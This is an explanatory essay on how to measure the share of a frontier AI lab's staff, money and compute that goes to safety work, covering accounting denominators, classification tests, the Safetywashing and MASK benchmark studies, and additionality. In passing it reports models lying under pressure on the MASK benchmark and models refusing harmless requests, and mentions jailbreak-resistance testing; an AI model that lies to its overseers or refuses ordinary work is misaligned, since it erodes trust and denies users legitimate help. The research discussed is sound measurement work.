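# What Counts as Safety Work in a Frontier AI Lab's Resources

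## What a safety share measures

A safety share is the fraction of an AI developer's resources that goes to safety work. Safety work is meant to keep AI models from doing harm, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon or by acting against the wishes of the people in charge of them. Analysts, critics and the companies themselves quote safety shares for frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

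As a formula:

*safety share = resources classed as safety work ÷ a stated total*

A safety share is the amount of a resource used for safety work divided by the total amount used. Both amounts have to be in the same unit, which can be people, money or compute (the processing time on specialised chips used to train and run models). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reported Anthropic's estimate that safety work took about 6% of its AI research and development compute between July 13 and July 20. The share could easily have been different in another week, or if it had been measured by payroll instead of compute.

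Companies publish such figures to inform a debate about themselves. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) lists three things the public should be able to track, which are the allocation of compute, the amount of AI research done by AI, and the quality of human oversight of AI agents. The stated reason is that the world is considering whether to slow frontier development and needs more information to decide.

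Critics use the same sort of evidence against the companies. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) records an exchange in which Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, gave nine reasons to doubt Anthropic's commitment, including the large amount of compute it spends on speeding up its own AI research. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that this was ordinary business and listed steps that had hurt the company commercially, including its support for SB 53, a California AI safety law, and the delayed release of its model Mythos. The two lists are hard to compare. A delayed launch can be very expensive without adding to a safety share, because it uses no staff or chips and appears in the accounts only as lower revenue.

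Other people have reasons to want the safety share too. A foundation deciding whether to fund safety research outside the labs would like to know how much goes on inside them, but that is an amount, and it can grow while the share falls. A legislator drafting a disclosure rule needs a figure that means the same thing at every company. A job seeker may take the share as a rough sign of how much backing a safety team gets.

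### Choosing the numerator, the denominator and the unit

In an imaginary lab with 1,000 employees, 60 do research on making models safer and another 40 find and ban the accounts of people who abuse the product. The lab's safety share by headcount is 6% if only the researchers count and 10% if both groups do. The figures differ because they use different definitions of safety work, and most of the disagreement about real safety shares has the same cause.

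The denominator depends on which of a company's many totals we choose, and these can differ widely. For the first half of 2026, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives revenue of $16.286 billion and an operating loss of $693 million, which together imply operating costs of about $17 billion. Compute and infrastructure made up $8.945 billion of that. Anthropic also recorded a separate expense of $72.388 billion. This is most easily understood as a paper cost, which arose because certain financing instruments, such as notes that convert into shares, became more expensive to honour as the company's value rose.

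Now suppose, purely for illustration, that a company with these accounts spent $500 million on safety in those six months.

| Denominator | Size | Safety share of a hypothetical $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| Compute and infrastructure | $8.9 billion | 5.6% |
| Operating costs | $17.0 billion | 2.9% |
| Operating costs plus the paper expense | $89.4 billion | 0.6% |

The top row is a share only if the whole $500 million was spent on compute, because a share compares a part with the whole that contains it. Dividing researchers' salaries by a chip bill gives only a ratio of two unrelated costs. The arithmetic in the bottom row is sound, but the result is close to useless because revaluing a convertible note takes no resources away from research.

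A safety share can also change quickly because total spending does. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports revenue of $11,555 million and operating income of $974 million for the second quarter of 2026, then revenue of $16,956 million and an operating loss of $567 million for the third. Operating costs thus rose from about $10.6 billion to about $17.5 billion in one quarter. If safety spending had stayed flat, its share of those costs would have fallen by about two fifths, and even if it had grown by half, its share would have fallen slightly. A reader who saw only the two percentages might wrongly conclude that the company had cut safety spending.

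The choice of unit matters because people, compute and money do not travel together. People are the unit that an outsider can most easily estimate, which is why headcount tallies exist at all. But research teams differ a great deal in how much compute each person uses. Let safety researchers be a fraction *p* of a lab's research staff, and let each of them use *k* times as much compute as the average colleague elsewhere. Safety's share of the research compute is then

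*pk ÷ (pk + 1 − p)*

If 10% of researchers work on safety (*p*) and use half as much compute per person as their colleagues (*k*), safety's share of compute is 5.3%. If they use twice as much, it is 18.2%. In the first case, a lab could accurately report its safety share for the same week as 10%, measured by headcount, or about 5%, measured by compute.

Headcount also misses work that employees do not do themselves. Anthropic tests its classifiers, the automated filters that block dangerous requests, partly by paying outsiders who find ways around them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes an automated system for the same job, which the company compared with the bounties it ran on its biological-weapons classifiers between April and September 2026. In October, Anthropic said it had met its goal of having the automated system match or exceed what all the bounty hunters together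 could find. Neither the bounty payments nor the compute for the automated system would add much to a count of safety staff.

Measuring in dollars puts salaries, chips and bounties on one scale, but it also makes the safety share depend on prices. Anthropic attributed its third-quarter loss primarily to $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments and $2.0 billion of charges for a donation-matching programme. According to Rijo, the amended filing describes the short-term compute as significantly more expensive than comparable compute under multi-year contracts. The same safety experiment would therefore cost more if it ran on the short-term machines, even though researchers would learn the same thing from it.

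### The work inside a frontier lab

Later sections cover disputes over which kinds of a lab's work belong in the numerator. Pretraining is the first stage of building a model, in which it learns to predict text from an enormous collection of examples. Post-training is all later training, including training on human preferences, and it turns the text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions. Alignment research looks for ways to make a model behave as its developers intend, including when nobody is checking. Interpretability is research into what happens inside a model when it produces an output. Evaluation means testing what a model can do and tends to do, before and after release.

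Safeguards are measures against misuse of a model that is already available to customers. Anthropic's *voluntary commitments* mentions usage rules, classifiers and a channel for reporting safety problems. Security staff protect the company's own systems from intruders, especially the files that contain a trained model. Policy staff deal with governments and try to shape the rules the company operates under. Product teams build the applications and programming interfaces that customers pay for.

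Few of these are clearly either safety work or capabilities work (work whose main result is a system that can do more, or do it more cheaply). Anthropic's page *Alignment* describes the Alignment team's research on the risks of AI models and on keeping future ones "helpful, honest, and harmless". The team also works out the ideal persona for Claude, the company's assistant, which every customer interacts with. By this description, helpfulness is a safety goal as well as what the product teams sell.

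Evaluation work is similarly mixed. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* describes the group's task as stress-testing AI systems to learn the full extent of their capabilities, with attention to cybersecurity, national security and autonomous systems. The group's recent output includes a service that looks for vulnerabilities in open-source projects that opt in. This work is protective, but anyone classifying the group's hours would have to decide whether protecting other people's software counts as making AI safe.

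The mixture is even more obvious in policy work. Anthropic describes stress-testing the effects of advanced AI on national security with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and then makes its case for faster US permits for geothermal, gas and nuclear power projects. Most people would call the stress-testing safety work, while faster permits help supply electricity for AI. A count by department includes or excludes both, and a count by task needs records of how many hours each person spent on each task.

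### What the accounts contain

Financial accounts sort a company's spending by what it bought, so they don't show how much went to safety. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the AI industry, has broken down the spending of three developers into compute for research and development, other compute (mainly inference, which means running finished models), staffing, and a remainder, with no separate category for safety.

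| Share of total expenses | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, first three quarters of 2025 | Z.ai, first half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R&D compute | 42% | 45% | 59% |
| Inference compute | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| Staffing | 30%, including other costs | 15% | 23% |
| Other | (included above) | 27% | 15% |
| Total expenses | $9.7 billion | $314 million | $312 million |

The percentages are calculated from Epoch AI's dollar figures, and the quality of the data varies by column. MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, went public in January 2026 and had to release detailed financial documents. The Anthropic column relies on press reports from shortly before the end of 2025. Epoch used the reported $4.1 billion for training models as the R&D compute figure and calculated inference costs from a reported gross margin of 40% on $4.5 billion of revenue. It could not divide the remaining $2.9 billion between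 staff and everything else. Epoch calls its Anthropic estimates somewhat speculative.

Better data in these categories would not produce a safety share, because safety spending can fall under every row of the table and no row contains only safety spending. A safety researcher's salary belongs under staffing, and the researcher's experiments belong under R&D compute. Classifiers that screen customers' requests run alongside the product, so their cost most naturally belongs under inference. A fee for an outside tester would probably go under "other".

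Anthropic's decision to sell shares to the public revealed far more financial detail than press reports had. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing that the US Securities and Exchange Commission requires before such a sale, mentions safety on its cover. Anthropic describes itself there as a public benefit corporation. This legal form requires it to balance stockholders' financial interests with the interests of people affected by its conduct and with its stated purpose, which is to responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Anthropic also describes a trust that can elect a majority of the board. The trust's members have no financial stake in the company and have expertise in AI safety and other fields. These provisions determine who makes decisions and what they must consider, but do not set an amount for safety.

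The filing follows the usual accounting practice of grouping its headline costs by what was bought. Compute and infrastructure expense, which rose to $8.945 billion from $2.334 billion in the first half of 2025, is a single line. On the ordinary meaning of the words, it would cover both an interpretability experiment and a customer's coding session. The amendment of November 2 added purchase commitments and leases of about $895.4 billion, almost all for compute and infrastructure, and these are also grouped by what was bought. In the same amendment, Anthropic warned investors that it might "imminently" reach the point at which, under its own safety policy, AI has dramatically accelerated progress. The warning describes a risk but includes no figure that could be used as the numerator of a safety share.

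Zvi Mowshowitz, the commentator who recorded the exchange between Calvin and Amodei, got the impression from Anthropic's filing that the company was playing down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. He lists this among ten main points in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). It is a judgement about how Anthropic presents itself to investors, and a combined compute bill can't support or refute it.

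Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) is closer to the subject but less like accounting. The company plans to publish such a report every year to show its progress against its charter. Each of the report's five parts is named for a state of the world that Anthropic wants to bring about. The first is that "the technical problems of AI safety are solved", and the second is that safe practice has become universal and is backed by law. The foreword offers results as evidence, for example that defenders using Claude found more than 33,000 serious security flaws in widely used software. A safety share measures the resources that go into safety work, which such results don't reveal, since finding the flaws could have taken a small team a month or a large one a year.

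Anthropic has given a reason why some safety spending is hard to separate from commercial spending. In October 2026 it announced a fund that would hold 5% of its shares for public purposes, subject to stockholders' approval. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) says that the company keeps research on AI safety and interpretability in-house, along with biomedical research and discounts for nonprofits, because these activities have "both a public benefit component and for-profit value". The fund is for other things, such as large donations to charities or direct payments to particular groups of people, so its size doesn't indicate the size of the safety budget. If an interpretability project serves both the public and the business, its cost appears in the accounts once, as compute and salaries. The test used to classify the project determines whether all, part or none of that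 cost counts in the numerator of the safety share.

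## Classifying by purpose, subject, team or effect

People can sort a lab's projects into safety work and everything else by why the lab runs them, what they are about, who works on them, or what they change.

| Test | A project is safety work if... | Evidence an auditor would need |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | the people who approved it did so mainly to prevent harm from AI | Proposals and compute requests from before the results came in, and interviews with the people who approved them |
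| Subject | its topic appears on an agreed list of safety topics | The list, and the project's code, data and write-up |
| Team | the people doing it belong to a unit that the company has designated as a safety unit | An organisation chart, and payroll and compute records for each team |
| Effect | it improves safety by more than the accompanying gain in general capability would explain | Safety and capability scores for a model with and without the project's method |

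The tests can disagree even about a simple case. Suppose a lab uses 20,000 chip-hours on research in one week (a chip-hour is one chip running for one hour), and two of its teams each use 1,000 on the same experiment. They train copies of a model that tends to give false answers when a prompt puts pressure on it, until the answers under pressure match the answers to neutral questions. The teams use identical code and data and produce identical models, but they have different purposes. The deception team, in the lab's safety department, wants to keep future models from misleading the people who supervise them. The product team wants shoppers to trust a sales assistant.

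Under the purpose test or the team test, only the deception team's chip-hours count, so the experiment adds 5 percentage points to the lab's safety share. The subject and effect tests depend on the experiment itself, so either both runs count and add 10 points, or neither does and the share gains nothing.

### Reasons, topics and departments

The purpose test handles failed research well. If the training had not worked, the lab would still have used 1,000 chip-hours trying to prevent deception, and a measure of resources used should include them. The test goes wrong when a sincere project mostly makes models more capable. A researcher looking for better ways to supervise advanced AI may end up with a more efficient way to train any model, and all the project's resources would still count in the numerator.

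Stated purposes are also easy to adjust. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) warned that researchers may present capabilities work as safety work to appeal to grantmakers. Managers could do the same in their compute requests once they know an auditor will read them. Sometimes the stated purpose covers a whole programme. Anthropic launched its Fellows Program to speed up AI safety research, giving a small group of fellows six months of funding and mentorship. An auditor could accept that aim and still not know whether a particular fellow's project stayed close to it.

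The subject test needs a list of topics. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) divides safety research into robustness (withstanding attacks and unusual situations), monitoring (detecting hazards, such as hidden behaviour in a model), alignment (making the model itself less hazardous) and systemic safety (reducing wider risks, such as malicious uses of AI). Under this list, a defence against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions) is safety work even if a product engineer built it to protect the company's reputation. That seems right, because the defence works equally well whoever built it.

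Truthfulness is a harder case. Hendrycks and Mazeika note that it can mean accuracy, calibration (having the right amount of confidence) or honesty, and that greater accuracy is plainly a gain in capability. If "truthfulness" is on the safety list, a project that only teaches a model more facts will count as safety work. Many other topics have the same problem. The essay *Capabilities ∩ alignment research* defines alignment work as "ensuring AI systems are safe, reliable, and aligned with human values" and capabilities work as "enhancing and expanding the abilities of AI systems". It then lists a great many topics that serve both, including factual accuracy, instruction-following, interpretability and better reasoning. An auditor who put all of them on the safety list would count a large part of ordinary model development as safety work.

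The team test is the easiest to apply, since companies already keep payroll records by department. It also includes support work that the subject and effect tests exclude. If an engineer spends a month repairing the deception team's data pipeline, the team needs that repair to run its experiments, but the engineer is not working on a safety topic or changing any model.

Ren and colleagues call the team test's main error "safety by association". People tend to treat a paper as safety research if it comes from a safety team or a famous safety researcher, even when it would pass as ordinary capabilities research with a different framing and author list. The test is also easy to exploit. The lab in the example could raise the experiment's contribution from 5 points to 10 by moving the product team into the safety department, without changing the research.

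### Capabilities externalities

Hendrycks and Mazeika explain the reasoning behind the effect test by imagining a researcher who starts from model A and wants a better score on some measure of safety. Model B has a better safety score than A and the same general capability, while model C is better on both. Model C's extra capability is a capabilities externality, a gain in general capability that is a side effect of safety work.

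They do not consider such gains bad in themselves. A more intelligent model may avoid more accidents, but it may also do more damage if someone misuses it or it acts destructively. Model C may not be a clear improvement, as model B is, because its overall effect on safety is mixed. They advise researchers to measure and report a method's effects on both safety and general capability. The aim is to improve the ratio of safety to capabilities or, more cautiously, to avoid capabilities externalities as far as possible.

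Their worked example is anomaly detection, in which a model has to identify inputs unlike anything in its training data. More accurate image classifiers also tend to be better at this. But some methods improve anomaly detection without making the classifier much more accurate, which puts them close to model B. Pretraining, which researchers developed to make models more accurate, also turned out to help with robustness and monitoring. Training on user preferences (RLHF) can make models more capable, because users prefer smarter ones.

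Some researchers object that certain long-term safety problems can't be studied without first advancing capabilities. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that many neglected problems don't require this, and that safety researchers can leave capabilities to the rest of the field and use the results later. This advice is about choosing projects, so it is less useful to an auditor, who has to classify projects a lab has already chosen, including some that produced a model C.

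A ratio also ignores size. Suppose project X raises safety by 1 unit and capability by 0.1, while project Y raises safety by 10 and capability by 2. X has the better ratio, 10 against 5. If each unit of capability does as much harm as *λ* units of safety do good, the net benefits are

*X: 1 − 0.1λ  Y: 10 − 2λ*

and Y is better whenever *λ* is below about 4.7. People who disagree about how dangerous more capable AI would be will use different values of *λ*, and can reach opposite verdicts on the same two projects with the same measurements in front of them.

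In the two-team example, the product team gets credit under the effect test if its training makes the model more honest without changing its general capability. That is reasonable, because the lab now has a more honest model whatever the team intended. The test works badly for research that changes no model. If the deception team had used its chip-hours to find out that an existing model deceives its testers, neither of the model's scores would change and the work would get no credit.

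### The *Safetywashing* study

Ren and colleagues applied this reasoning to benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks researchers use to compare models. They asked whether safety benchmarks measure anything distinct from general capability.

They began by giving each model a capability score. They collected results for 27 base models, which have been through pretraining only, and 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. In the resulting table *B*, each row is a model and each column is a benchmark, rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. They then used principal component analysis to find PC₁, the weighted combination of benchmarks on which the models differ most. The score of model *i* is its position along that combination:

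*capability scoreᵢ = (B · PC₁)ᵢ*

They analysed base and chat models separately. This one number accounted for 70.8% of the variation in results among chat models and 78.3% among base models. Mixtral 8x22B Instruct, a strong open model at the time, scored 4.85, and the tiny Qwen-1.5 0.5B-Chat scored −7.56.

Ren and colleagues next ran the models on safety benchmarks, scaled so that higher scores meant safer models, and calculated the Spearman correlation between safety and capability scores. This measures how similarly the two sets of scores rank the models. It is 100% if the rankings are identical, −100% if one is the reverse of the other, and near zero if they are unrelated. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other. The researchers treated anything below 40% as low.

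| Benchmark | Intended subject | Correlation with capability (chat models) |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Supervising very capable models | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Moral knowledge | 82.2% |
| ANLI | Resistance to tricky text | 81.5% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Alignment with human preferences | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Bias in decisions about people | 33.2% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resistance to jailbreaks | −31.4% |
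| MACHIAVELLI | Ethical behaviour in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's opinions | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lack of knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Correlations with training compute were mostly similar. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of safety benchmarks inadvertently measure general capability. This allows what they call safetywashing, in which a company or researcher presents a capability gain as progress on safety. They propose defining AI safety research as a set of goals "empirically separable from generic capabilities advancements". They also want researchers who create new safety benchmarks to report the correlation with capability, because they found that plausible arguments about a topic predicted that correlation poorly.

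Calibration is a good example, because the answer depends on the formula. A calibrated model that is 70% confident is right 70% of the time. One common measure, the Brier score, is the sum of two parts:

*Brier score = calibration error + refinement term*

Lower is better for both parts. If a model always has confidence *c* and is right a fraction *p* of the time, the calibration error is (*p* − *c*)² and the refinement term is *p*(1 − *p*). A model that is 60% confident and right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is 95% confident and right 95% of the time. Their Brier scores are 0.24 and 0.0475, because the second model is right more often. Across chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while a measure based on calibration error alone had a correlation of 20.1%.

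Ren and colleagues say that tests of weapons knowledge are generally not prone to safetywashing. This is true in the sense that a company cannot improve its WMDP score just by training a bigger model, because WMDP gives higher scores to models that know fewer hazardous facts. But WMDP scores have a correlation of −87.5% with general capability, which is as close a link as 87.5% would be. A benchmark can therefore resist safetywashing without measuring anything separate from general capability.

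Rankings also leave out the size of a gain. A safety score that rises by a tenth of a point with each larger model has the same correlation as one that rises sharply. Ren and colleagues mention a "slope" to address this, but a reader of *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a post presenting their study, noted that the methods section doesn't define it.

### Studies since 2024

Several of the same researchers later built a benchmark of the kind they had asked for. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) measures honesty separately from accuracy. It uses neutral questions to establish what a model believes, then a prompt that gives the model a reason to lie, to see whether it will contradict that belief. Across 27 models, training compute had a correlation of 87.3% with accuracy and −59.9% with honesty. So a lab that trained a larger model could expect it to know more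 facts but not to lie less. The honesty score is generous because it counts a model that dodges the question as not having lied. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied in only 26.6% of cases, but none of the leading models was openly honest in more than 46%.

The two teams in the example could use this benchmark to check what their training did. A rise in accuracy alone would be a capability gain, even if the deception team reported it as progress on truthfulness. Either team's training would pass the effect test if it raised honesty without changing accuracy.

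In September 2026, Desai, Truong and colleagues published the nearest thing to a replication, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept 48 of them for the main analysis. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with one another, which broadly supports the earlier finding. The pattern held for models from before and after October 2024. The researchers also found that the accuracy score of BBQ, a popular test of social bias, was closer to reasoning benchmarks than to other bias benchmarks. A typical BBQ question describes a man and a woman and asks which is strong, when nothing in the text settles it. A model may pick the man because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly.

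Refusal was different, in that models that scored well on refusing harmful requests tended to score badly on not refusing harmless ones, and the two abilities were distinct. This matters for the effect test because a team could improve its refusal score by making a model refuse nearly everything, and general capability might not change at all. The result would look like model B to anyone who measured only refusals.

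Desai and colleagues also separated benchmarks that use another language model as the judge from the rest. They found that a shared scoring method strongly predicted that two benchmarks would correlate, while a shared subject did not. Some of the apparent difference between a safety benchmark and a set of multiple-choice capability tests may therefore come from the format.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) found similar problems with tests for AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. In one test, R-Judge, a model reads records of what an agent did and decides whether each is unsafe. The correlation with MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, was 71% when the score gave equal weight to safe and unsafe records, but only 16% when the score was the share of harmless records that the model recognised as harmless. R-Judge could therefore measure mostly capability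 or hardly measure it at all, depending on which score is used.

A worse fault of R-Judge's headline score, F1, is that it gives no direct credit for recognising a harmless record. F1 combines the share of unsafe records a model catches with the share of its alarms that are right. If a fraction *π* of the records are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" scores 2*π*/(1 + *π*). In R-Judge *π* is 52.7%, so this program would score 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models that produced usable answers.

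Small samples can also make correlations misleading. The 16% correlation was 85% when Wang and colleagues had tested only nine models. The correlation between R-Judge and a test of harmful tasks was −64% among seven models, which suggested a trade-off, but 2% among 18. The *Safetywashing* figures come from at most 26 chat models, so small differences between those figures probably mean little.

### From a correlation to a verdict on the work

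To get from these correlations to a lab's safety share, someone would need an argument like this one:

1. Across models, scores on a safety benchmark rise with general capability.
2. So a developer can raise the score by training a more capable model.
3. So a project that raised the score did no more for safety than a capability gain would have done.
4. So the project would have been unnecessary, and its cost does not belong in the numerator.

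The first premise holds for about half of the benchmarks that Ren and colleagues tested. The second is plausible, though a correlation alone doesn't prove it. Labs with the most compute may also do the most safety training, so safety and capability could rise together even if neither caused the other. Base models offer a partial check because they haven't had that training. Among them, TruthfulQA's correlation with capability was still 69.7%, so much of the link probably comes from pretraining.

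The third step does not follow. The correlation compares different models, whereas a safety project usually changes one model. Anomaly detection improves with accuracy across ordinary image classifiers, but some methods improve it without changing accuracy. Similarly, the Brier score is misleading for comparing models but can still be fair for comparing calibration methods on a single model. Ren and colleagues accept this about the Brier score, but they worry that researchers don't keep to such rules. They give the example of robustness research, where early metrics controlled for capability and later work moved away from them. That is a good reason to doubt a company that announces safety progress based on a benchmark score. It is a much weaker reason to doubt a project that has before-and-after results for the same model.

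There is some evidence that targeted work has an effect of its own. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of failures in AI agents, reports that training aimed at safe behaviour reduced agents' vulnerability substantially more than expected from general scaling.

The fourth step requires predicting what would have happened without the project. Ren and colleagues suggest that safety researchers may do better to skip a problem if more capable models are likely to solve it. But those later models may solve it partly because their developers reused the earlier safety work. A company might also have paid for the work anyway for commercial reasons. Judging this, a question of additionality, requires evidence about the company's incentives.

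A low correlation doesn't settle the matter either. Ren and colleagues say that it doesn't guarantee a benchmark's quality. A benchmark that gave every model a random score would have a correlation near zero with capability and would measure nothing. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found significant technical and conceptual shortcomings.

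An auditor could not work out chip-hours from a benchmark, even a perfect one. TruthfulQA's 81.2% doesn't mean that 81.2% of the cost of truthfulness research belongs to capabilities. To use the effect test in its accounts, a lab would have to compare models with and without each project's method and decide how large an improvement is enough. It would also have to wait for the results, which can easily take months, whereas Anthropic's estimate of 6% covered a single week in July.

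## Safety work that a company would have done anyway

A filter that blocks dangerous requests can count as safety work by its purpose, subject, effect and the team that builds it, even if no customer would have bought the product without it. The stricter counterfactual criterion counts work as safety investment only if the company would not have done it anyway to make a profit, satisfy customers or comply with the law.

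The amount of work that passes is its additionality:

*additionality = actual safety work − safety work expected without a safety motive*

The baseline is the safety work a company would have done anyway. In a hypothetical company of 1,000 people, 100 build misuse filters. Business customers would have required the work of 70 of them, because they don't want their chatbots to help criminals. Under the counterfactual criterion, only the other 30 count, so the company's safety share by headcount is 3% instead of 10%.

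Suppose a lab has 100 people doing safety work and its customers would have required 70 of them anyway. The additional 30 represent an amount of work rather than particular employees. All 100 may share the same tasks, so an auditor could not pick out the additional ones on the payroll. The result is also very sensitive to the baseline. If the auditor can say only that customers would have required between 60 and 80 people, then anywhere from 20 to 40 are additional, so an uncertainty of one seventh either way in the baseline produces a twofold range in the result.

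A company would usually have done some safety work anyway. CNAS's *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), a discussion paper from a US national security think tank, predicts that commercial incentives will influence both the limits on misuse and how controllable AI systems are in use. The law also requires some safety work, so a count of additional work would mostly exclude compliance staff. Profit and law are hard to separate because, as Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, regulation shapes market incentives. For example, a hospital buying an AI system may insist on a filter mainly because it fears a lawsuit.

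### Commitment and cost

People cite safety shares as evidence of a company's commitment to safety. The argument for the criterion is that commitment means bearing a cost, and profitable work has no net cost to the company, so it is not evidence of commitment and does not belong in the numerator.

This argument has some force, because expensive behaviour is hard to fake. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) uses the term "fakeability" for how easily someone can send a signal without performing the act it should accompany. Any company can say that it cares about safety, but employing 30 people to do work that no customer asked for is harder to fake, since the company has to pay them every month.

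But showing commitment is only one use of a safety share. A government that wants to know whether enough people are working on filters should count all 100, because a filter that stops someone from getting help with a biological weapon protects the intended victims whether or not the developer makes money from it.

Some safeguards could increase risk by making a dangerous product good enough to sell. Suppose an AI agent often makes small mistakes and rarely makes a disastrous one. Fixing only the small mistakes may win over customers and lead to a much wider release while the disastrous mistake remains. This is a good reason to look closely at what a safeguard does, whether it makes or loses money.

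Commitment also probably doesn't always involve a cost. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, defines costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender will lose something if they back down. A company that publicly promises to test every model before release may pay little extra as long as it keeps the promise. Profit can also make a safeguard more dependable. A filter that customers pay for will probably survive a bad quarter or a new chief executive, while the company might cut the 30 additional people first.

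Profitable safety work can still mean giving up a larger profit. Suppose a lab has enough spare chips for one more project. A better filter would earn $3 million and a faster coding model would earn $5 million. If the lab builds the filter, it earns $2 million less than it could have. A company that cared only about money would have chosen the coding model, so the filter is additional even though it is profitable.

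A safety project could also look like a sacrifice in one year's accounts but a sound investment five years later. CSET lists investment in more interpretable AI models among its examples of costly signals, and classes it as a cost that a company pays up front but may offset over time.

### How the baseline moves

Suppose the company in the example, Company A, sells mostly to hospitals and banks, while Company B sells to people who want as few restrictions as possible.

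| Situation | People building filters | Baseline | Additional people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 100 | 70 | 30 |
| Company B | 40 | 5 | 35 |
| Company A, after a law requires 90 | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| Company A, after a law requires 110 | 110 | 110 | 0 |

Company B has more additional people than company A, even though it has less than half as many people building filters. The criterion penalises A for having customers who value safety. This is especially unfair if A attracted those customers by building a reputation for safety, because A's own earlier efforts would then have raised its baseline.

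A new law can have the same effect immediately. If it requires 90 people, A's additional staff fall from 30 to 10, even though no one changes jobs. If it requires 110, A must hire ten more people and is left with no additional staff.

Anthropic kept its Mythos-class models from the general public for months before releasing one of them, Fable 5, with extra safeguards. On June 12, 2026, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5. Anthropic suspended access for all users a day later, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), and the government lifted its restrictions within three weeks. Withholding these models from foreign customers was therefore voluntary in May, legally required in mid-June, and voluntary again in July.

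Legislation could reclassify many safety activities at once as work a company would have done anyway. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out principles for AI legislation and describes voluntary actions Anthropic has taken towards them. If Congress made those actions compulsory, they would no longer count as additional, and Anthropic would look less committed because it had persuaded legislators to require what it already did.

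Nobody can observe what a company would have done without a safety motive. An auditor could estimate it from customer contracts, or from rivals that sell similar products to similar customers, but rivals make a poor comparison if labs copy each other. Suppose every lab would have employed 50 people on filters, but one lab employed 100 and its example led the others to employ 70. An auditor comparing them would credit the first lab with 30 additional people instead of 50, and would miss the 20 extra people at each rival.

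Some evidence suggests that labs influence each other in this way. According to Fortune (2025), Amodei said that Anthropic was the first to publish a responsible scaling policy, a set of rules tying safeguards to a model's capabilities, and that it hoped others would follow. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026) calls the company's strategy deeply flawed but grants that it has probably improved some competitors' safety practices.

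### Risk, cost and replacement

People who argue about additionality often merge three questions:

- Does the work reduce risk?
- Does it cost the company anything?
- Would someone else have done it?

Company A's 30 additional people probably cost it something, but they may reduce risk only a little or not at all. They could make the filters so strict that customers complain, without stopping any more attacks. Or they could build an excellent filter that a university group would have published a month later, in which case the company has made a real sacrifice to make the filter available one month earlier.

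People often claim that theoretical safety research is less likely than empirical research to happen anyway. A theory of how very powerful AI systems would make decisions might apply to every developer's future models, but no developer can sell it today, so each has a reason to leave the work to others. A company that trains its chatbot not to produce racist remarks gets most of the benefit, and the fix may work only on its own model. Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who developed RLHF, has similarly argued that companies were bound to adopt it.

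This reasoning about incentives is plausible but has exceptions. Fortune reports that Anthropic openly shares its research on interpretability and on constitutional AI, a way of training a model with written principles, and that Amodei regards this research as a public good. Companies evidently do some research that rivals can use for free, although this work may also help them recruit staff.

Even if the claim is right, theory is not necessarily the better investment. Let *q* be the probability that nobody else would have done the work, and *r* the amount by which it reduces risk. The expected gain is

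*q × r*

A theoretical project with a *q* of 0.9 and an *r* of 1 has an expected gain of 0.9, while an empirical project with a *q* of 0.2 and an *r* of 10 has an expected gain of 2. A theory that turns out to have no bearing on real AI systems has an *r* of zero, so its gain is zero however unlikely it was that anyone else would produce it.

Outside funders have a further reason to care about replacement. If a foundation pays for a filter that a company would have built anyway, the company can spend the money it saves on capabilities work.

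### Amodei's list of costly choices

In his reply to Nathan Calvin in October 2026, Amodei listed safety decisions that he said had hurt Anthropic commercially. Calvin, who is in charge of strategy at the advocacy group Encode AI, had criticised the company's response to a backlash over its leaked draft of an AI safety bill. Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, dates Calvin's criticism to October 19 and Amodei's reply, a long post on X, to October 21. Mowshowitz reprints the reply, in which Amodei describes the decisions as "very costly to us commercially while having strong safety benefits". There are nine, all from the previous year:

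- helping to pass SB 53 and other state AI laws
- putting very strict biological safeguards on its models
- delaying the general release of Mythos-class models
- publishing the essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*
- clashing with the US Department of War, which wanted fewer limits on how it could use Claude
- supporting export controls
- refusing to sell to companies controlled from China
- publishing extensive reports on its models and their risks
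- pledging 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund

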